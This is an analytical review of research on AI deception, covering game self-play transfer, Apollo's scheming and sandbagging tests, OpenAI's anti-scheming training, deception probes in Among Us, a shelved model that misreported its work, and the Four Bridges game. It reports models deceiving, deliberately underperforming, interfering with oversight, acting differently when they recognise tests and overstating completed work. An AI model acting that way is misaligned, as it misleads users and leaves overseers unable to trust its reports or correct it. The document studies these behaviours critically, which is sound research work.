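Training a language model on games can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple trading game, and Kuhn Poker, a two-player game with three cards. After training on all three, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained only on Kuhn Poker reached 43.4%. The researchers found that habits such as working through a problem case by case appeared both in the games and in the mathematics, though they had not trained the models to use these habits in mathematics.

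If a way of reasoning can transfer from poker to algebra, bluffing might transfer too. Liu and colleagues report a related result, though they did not measure honesty. They tested their models on Truth and Deception, a game none of the models had trained on. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 49.6% of games and the copy trained on poker won 81.6%.

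The copy trained on noughts and crosses, where both players see everything and nobody can bluff, won 79.9%, so nearly all of that rise must have come from something the two kinds of training share, such as following the rules of a game or thinking before answering. Without this comparison, the rise could easily have been mistaken for bluffing carried over from poker. When the specialist models played one another at Truth and Deception, the poker model did slightly worse than the noughts-and-crosses model, winning 45.4% of its games compared with 48.7%.

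He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested honesty outside the game. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two other games with hidden roles. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won, and was then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded wins and penalised malformed moves. It learned both to hide its role and to identify players who were hiding theirs. In the main run, it took one seat against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemma-3-27B, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates. A separate self-play run broke down after about 90 updates, so the results below do not come from self-play.

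In the games, the model deceived differently after training. As a hidden player, it stated something it knew to be false in 20% of its speeches before training and in 7% after 240 updates. Over the same period, the share of speeches in which it accused someone it knew to be innocent rose from 17% to 40%. The other players could often check a false statement against the record of the game, but they could not refute a vague suspicion.

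He and colleagues then gave the model 290 conversations in which it acted as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product it was selling.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partly lied | Stated a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

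Outright falsehoods fell by half, while partial lies, which conceal or dodge the point, doubled. Reinforcement learning made no significant difference to the share of truthful answers. On these figures, games built around deception did not make the model dishonest more often, but they may have shifted its dishonesty away from claims that someone could check, as happened in the games.

That match is the most direct evidence so far that a style of deception can spread from a game to an assistant's work, but it has other possible explanations. The imitation stage had already cut the length of the model's replies by about half, and a model that says less will leave more out and assert fewer falsehoods. After reinforcement learning, the model also did nothing on about 4% of its turns. It may have learned general caution from the reward for winning, since hidden players can give themselves away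 by talking and villagers can by revealing too much. He and colleagues trained no comparison model on a game without hidden roles, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

Another of their findings is evidence against deception spreading widely. As a hidden player, the model raised its win rate against Gemma from 51.9% after imitation to 74.4% after 180 updates. Against a newer Qwen model it had not met in training, it won 37.5% of games both before and after those updates, although its skill at finding hidden players carried over. Much of what it learned about deceiving was therefore probably specific to Gemma, like the simulated wrestlers' tricks that worked only on their training partners. This result gives no reason to expect a general skill at deceiving, though a model could still become more willing to deceive without becoming better at it.

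The lessons a model writes down from a game can also be used outside it. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), models keep a file of lessons from their own matches and read it before playing again. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, developed elaborate deception strategies, written in plain language. The researchers warn that someone could use such a file to prompt deception elsewhere. The model's weights don't change, so a person would have to copy the lessons into another system. This is closer to Park and colleagues' worry that research on games could contribute to deceptive products than to deception spreading by itself.

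### The missing experiment

Liu and colleagues had the right comparison groups but did not test honesty. He and colleagues tested it without those groups. An experiment with both would start from copies of one model and train each by self-play for the same number of steps, rewarding only wins.

| Group | Players hide information | Misleading others pays |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn Poker | Yes | Yes |
| Noughts and crosses | No | No |
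| A cooperative card game with hidden hands | Yes | No |
| No further training | – | – |

The noughts-and-crosses group is the essential control, because it shows how self-play affects honesty when the game has no hidden information. The cooperative game would show whether any further effect comes from bluffing or from practice at keeping track of what others know. The researchers should also confirm that the poker group learned to bluff, by counting how often it bets with the worst card. If it did not, a lack of spread would not be evidence that trained deception stays narrow.

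All four groups would then hold the same conversations as assistants. A lie would help the assistant reach its goal in some conversations and gain it nothing in others. A few should resemble a game, in case the bluffing depends on a cue. Judges who don't know which group wrote an answer would mark falsehoods and omissions separately and account for answer length. With 290 conversations per group and rates near 50%, a difference of less than about eight percentage points could easily be chance. Training runs also vary, so each group needs several.

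The experiment would need only modest compute by the standards of the field. Liu and colleagues trained a model of this size in about 25 hours on eight high-end processors, and they have released their code. Three trained groups with three runs each would take a little over nine days on the same hardware.

If the poker group became less honest than the noughts-and-crosses group, game examples would provide evidence about assistants that a feint by AlphaStar can't. If both groups changed by the same amount, the cause would be self-play or further training in general, not bluffing. The generality claim could still be true in that case, since the instrumental argument doesn't require an assistant to have learned deception from a game.

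A second version could test the effect of framing by keeping the cards, chips and payoffs the same but describing each bet in the prompt as a statement to a client who relies on it. If the inoculation account is right, the model trained with this prompt should later deceive people more often than the one told it was playing poker.

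## What tests of general-purpose models add

Researchers can give an assistant a task in which hiding something would help and record what it does, rather than infer its behavior from a game. Such tests examine the general-purpose systems that the generality claim is about, so they could make the game examples unnecessary. But they can have the same faults as the AlphaStar example. The prompt may supply the goal, researchers may run no comparison or overstate the results, and outsiders may be unable to check the record.

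### Goals supplied in the prompt

In December 2024 Apollo Research, an independent lab that studies AI systems' capacity for deception, published tests of what it called in-context scheming. To scheme, a model needs a goal, awareness of its own situation, and the ability to conclude that deception serves the goal, according to *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025). In one test, as Summerfield and colleagues describe it, the prompt gave the model a goal such as making public transport more efficient and added "Nothing else matters." The model then came across information that its developers wanted something else, and had a chance to interfere with their oversight.

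*Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*, a summary of the study, reports that of the six models tested, OpenAI's o1 was generally the most prone to scheming and GPT-4o the least. Apollo concluded that the five models other than GPT-4o could scheme.

The prompt supplies much of what the instrumental argument assumes. It gives the model an outcome to pursue and weakens its reasons not to deceive by telling it to disregard everything else, which would include honesty. StarCraft's rules and rewards do the same for AlphaStar. The tests add evidence about how a model finds a deceptive action. AlphaStar could learn a decoy over thousands of games, but these models worked out what to do within a single session.

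Another of Apollo's tests had a better comparison. Apollo prompted a model with the goal of advancing mathematics research. In one version, the model also learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored worse in that version and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

Written reasoning can provide evidence about intention that match records cannot, and AlphaStar left none. But this evidence is incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the answer, but the models' reasoning mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. A written plan to underperform is therefore fairly good evidence that the model intended to do so, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it had no such plan.

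Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* acknowledges that the 2024 tests mix capability (what a model can do) with propensity (what it tends to do), and that it is hard to base real-world recommendations on them. The generality claim is about propensity. When a model schemes after reading "Nothing else matters", we learn that it can scheme, but much less about how often it would do so for an ordinary user.

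### Training against covert action

OpenAI and Apollo later tested whether training could reduce this behaviour. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle bans covert actions and strategic deception. A covert action here means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

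The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The researchers who built them had not made the training tasks, and they used different methods. Some tests gave the model a goal. According to a talk on the project, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, others left the model to derive a goal from the context or act on a tendency of its own.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
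|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in OpenAI's Chat Deception test | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. This is causal evidence that recognising a test affects covert behaviour, and nobody has causal evidence of this kind for AlphaStar. It also makes the main result harder to interpret, because some of the drop may have come from the models recognising the tests.

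A made-up example shows how far recognising tests could distort the measured rates. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 35% of tests, its measured rate is 0.65 × 20% = 13%. If training teaches it to recognise 98% of them, the rate falls to 0.02 × 20% = 0.4%, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. OpenAI suggests only that recognition could explain some of the observed reduction.

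The Chat Deception test is probably more relevant to everyday use, because its conversations resemble real ones, such as those in which ChatGPT falsely says it has improved a user's code. Deception fell by only about half on this test, and OpenAI does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. OpenAI measured the two sets of rates differently, so they are not directly comparable. The test also includes prompts that might cause deception, so 14.2% is not the share of ordinary conversations in which a model deceives its user.

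OpenAI defines scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". Two of those words also made the surveys' account of AlphaStar too strong. But OpenAI says that covert actions are a proxy for scheming, and it describes the results as "consistent with" scheming in controlled tests.

Outsiders can check only part of the record. OpenAI and Apollo published sample transcripts, but only Apollo received access to the two models' hidden reasoning, and that access was limited and temporary. AlphaStar's games are easier to check because anyone can watch all of them.

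### What a probe can see in "Among Us"

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the popular deception game of the same name. Five Crewmates complete tasks on a spaceship while two Impostors try to kill them without being found out. After someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what happened and vote to eject a suspect.

*Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception* calls the deception "natural" because the prompt states the rules and the objective without demanding lies. But the prompt also tells a model that it is an Impostor, that it can perform "fake tasks", and that it must craft its speech carefully because everyone will vote. A model that pretends to repair the wiring has therefore chosen when to use a deception it was given, as Liu and Peng's boxers did with their fake punches.

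Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each a "Deception Elo", a rating adapted from chess. An Impostor with rating Rᵢ has an expected chance of winning of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_c − Rᵢ)/400)),

where R_c is the average rating of the Crewmates. A 100-point advantage means a 64% chance. The rating rises when an Impostor wins, whatever it said, so it measures success in a deceptive role and not deception itself. The distinction matters, because Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found in 1,100 games of "Among Us" that deception mostly took the form of equivocation and rarely improved win rates.

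The more useful part of the 2025 study looks inside a model. For each piece of text, Microsoft's Phi-4 produces 5,120 numbers at the middle layer of its network. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes

score = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of numbers, w and b are weights the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The examples came from a separate set of texts in which the prompt asked the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. On the game logs, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive output scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 would be guessing.

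A probe could distinguish a feint from a real attack that looks identical in match footage, provided the networks' internal activations differ. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this kind of separation with two specially trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. With the written reasoning removed so that the transcripts had the same structure, a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

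Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probe to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They do not claim that it detects deceptive intent or true but misleading statements. A feint such as marching an army north is not a statement, so a probe for feints would need its own training examples, consisting of marches whose purpose researchers already knew.

The "Among Us" figures need more caution than the hidden-goal result. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled the data after seeing each player's role and thoughts, and its deception label largely coincided with the Impostor role. The probe could therefore score well by detecting which role the prompt had assigned. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility and note that the probe also reacts to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion". A fairer test would compare an Impostor's deceptive turns with the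 same Impostor's honest ones.

However, the probe did not flag false answers to general-knowledge questions when no prompt had asked for dishonesty, so it was probably not just detecting falsehood. The researchers then tried to make Llama-3.3 more honest by changing internal features associated with honesty. Small changes had no effect and large ones produced nonsense, so it is unclear whether these features influence what the model says.

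A high AUROC can also make a probe seem more useful than it is in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of deceptive cases when set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to 1%. If 10 of every 1,000 actions were deceptive and the 56.8% and 2% rates applied to single actions, about 6 of the probe's 26 alarms would be correct. The imaginary StarCraft commentator got 8 out of 26 right, but feints were ten times as common in that example.

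The same probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts from a different model, Google's Gemini. It can therefore detect a transcript that looks deceptive, but it cannot show what Gemini represented when it produced the transcript.

### A shelved model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because the model had not met the company's safety standards in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report in the Business Times, repeats the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

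Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the model "wasn't honest" with testers about its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more narrowly that it did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorisation or for "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

As with AlphaStar, the press uses stronger wording than the developer, and the published accounts include no rates, test design or transcripts. An inaccurate report of finished work could be a lie, or the model could have lost track of a long task. OpenAI could distinguish these by checking whether the errors mostly overstate the work done, as they should if the model is deceptive. A model that has only lost track should sometimes also leave out work it did.

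Even so, this is better evidence than a journalist's remark about a feint. The people who reported the problem ran the tests themselves and cancelled a planned product launch because of the results, so they had little reason to exaggerate. The behaviour also concerns what a model tells the person it works for, who, unlike a StarCraft opponent, has not agreed to a contest. Engadget adds that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Publishing that investigation would inform the argument about AI deception more than the cancellation does.

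### Eight models and a death room

The newest study, *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), again uses a game, with much better controls than any of the older examples. Four language-model agents face four rooms, three of which contain food and one of which is a "death room". Only the informed agent knows which room is the death room, and the others do not know that anyone is informed. The agents exchange messages and then each commits to a room. An agent alone with food scores 2 points, two who share score 1 each, three or more score nothing, and an agent in the death room loses 1.

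If everyone knows which room to avoid and the four agents spread out as much as possible, two eat alone and two share. The group scores 6 points, so an agent equally likely to end up in any of these places averages 1.5. If one agent goes to the death room and the other three each eat alone, the group scores 5, but each survivor gets 2. The informed agent therefore has a modest incentive to let another agent enter the death room.

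The prompt contains no instruction to deceive. Each of eight leading models played the informed agent in 49 games, and across all 392 games Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73%. The rate was 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

The prompt tells every agent to maximise its score and tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that dishonesty is a rational strategy under these rules. They are right that this doesn't make the dishonesty less deceptive, but it does make it less surprising.

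The 73% also depends on a broad definition of deception. It includes games in which the informed agent stayed silent, which is arguably not deception on Mahon's view. This category accounted for 69% of Grok 4.6's games, although it also covers endorsing a plan that sent somebody to the death room. The two Claude models usually did something closer to a feint, proposing the death room to another agent. Only one of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge.

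Casey and colleagues then changed one thing, telling all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. It stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The number of games with a false statement rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed the deception rate only in Claude Opus 5, where it fell to 76%.

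This resembles the proposed test of whether a StarCraft agent stops feinting once the defender knows about its southern force. A fixed habit should not have changed when the other players learned that somebody was informed. But the other agents also seemed to press harder for an answer, so the models may have been responding to questions rather than reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Casey and colleagues think this pressure was a major cause. A test with scripted players who know that somebody is informed but never ask would distinguish between these explanations.

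Deception also gained the informed agent little. It ended up alone with food in 91% of games, and the rate was similar whether it was honest or deceptive. Even after an open warning, at least one other agent entered the death room in 81% of games, compared with 95% of games without one. A good score is therefore not enough to show that a model's deception helped it, and the same problem applies to the claim that feints helped AlphaStar win.

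In a separate set of games with a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers added an "honesty" direction to its internal activations. At the strongest setting, deception fell from 86% to 0%, and the model ate alone in 27% of games instead of 80%. Unlike the attempt in the "Among Us" study, this intervention changed behaviour, so the direction influences whether the model deceives. The model may have eaten alone less often partly because the other agents were quicker to believe a warning and act on it.

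The labels come from three judge models, which all gave the same label in 346 of the 392 games. People checked only 24 games, and their labels matched the exact category 85% of the time. Casey and colleagues say they will release the game and all its logs.

### How the tests compare with AlphaStar

| Evidence | Source of the goal | Comparison | Record open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's feints | Rewards for winning | None | All replays, but not the network |
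| Apollo's 2024 tests | Prompt | With and without a reason to underperform | Excerpts of the models' reasoning |
| OpenAI and Apollo, 2025 | Prompt, context or the model itself | Before and after training; edited reasoning | Sample transcripts |
| "Among Us" | Prompt assigns the role | Crewmates; false answers outside the game | Code, 400 complete games and the probe |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unpublished | Its predecessor | None |
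| Four Bridges | Prompt asks for the highest score | One changed sentence | Release promised |

Counting behaviour and changing one condition at a time are large improvements, but the scoring in "Among Us" and Four Bridges can reward deception. A sceptic who thinks models deceive only when something rewards it would have predicted much the same results, just as they would have predicted a learned feint.

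Chat Deception is harder for that sceptic to explain, because no game rewards the deception. But an ordinary explanation is still possible. If training rewards answers that look finished, a model may learn to say it has finished when it hasn't, just as AlphaStar could learn to use decoys because they helped it win. Developers could investigate this by training one copy of a model with checks on its claims and another without, then comparing how often each misreports its work.

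The Four Bridges results also include evidence against the generality claim as worded. GPT-5.6 Terra played for the same points as Claude Opus 5 and usually told the others which room to avoid, so agents do not always deceive when it would serve the goal in their prompt. Supporters of the claim could answer that Terra also had a goal of honesty. To keep the claim testable, they would then need to say what a model's goals are before seeing how it behaves.

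Language models learn from human writing, which contains many lies and schemes, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think the models had probably been trained on text about "Among Us". A language model's deception may therefore be copied from people, as AlphaStar's feints may have been. Ataraxos learned through self-play, without human games, so its bluffs are still clearer evidence than a language model's lies for the narrow claim that rewards alone can teach a program to mislead.
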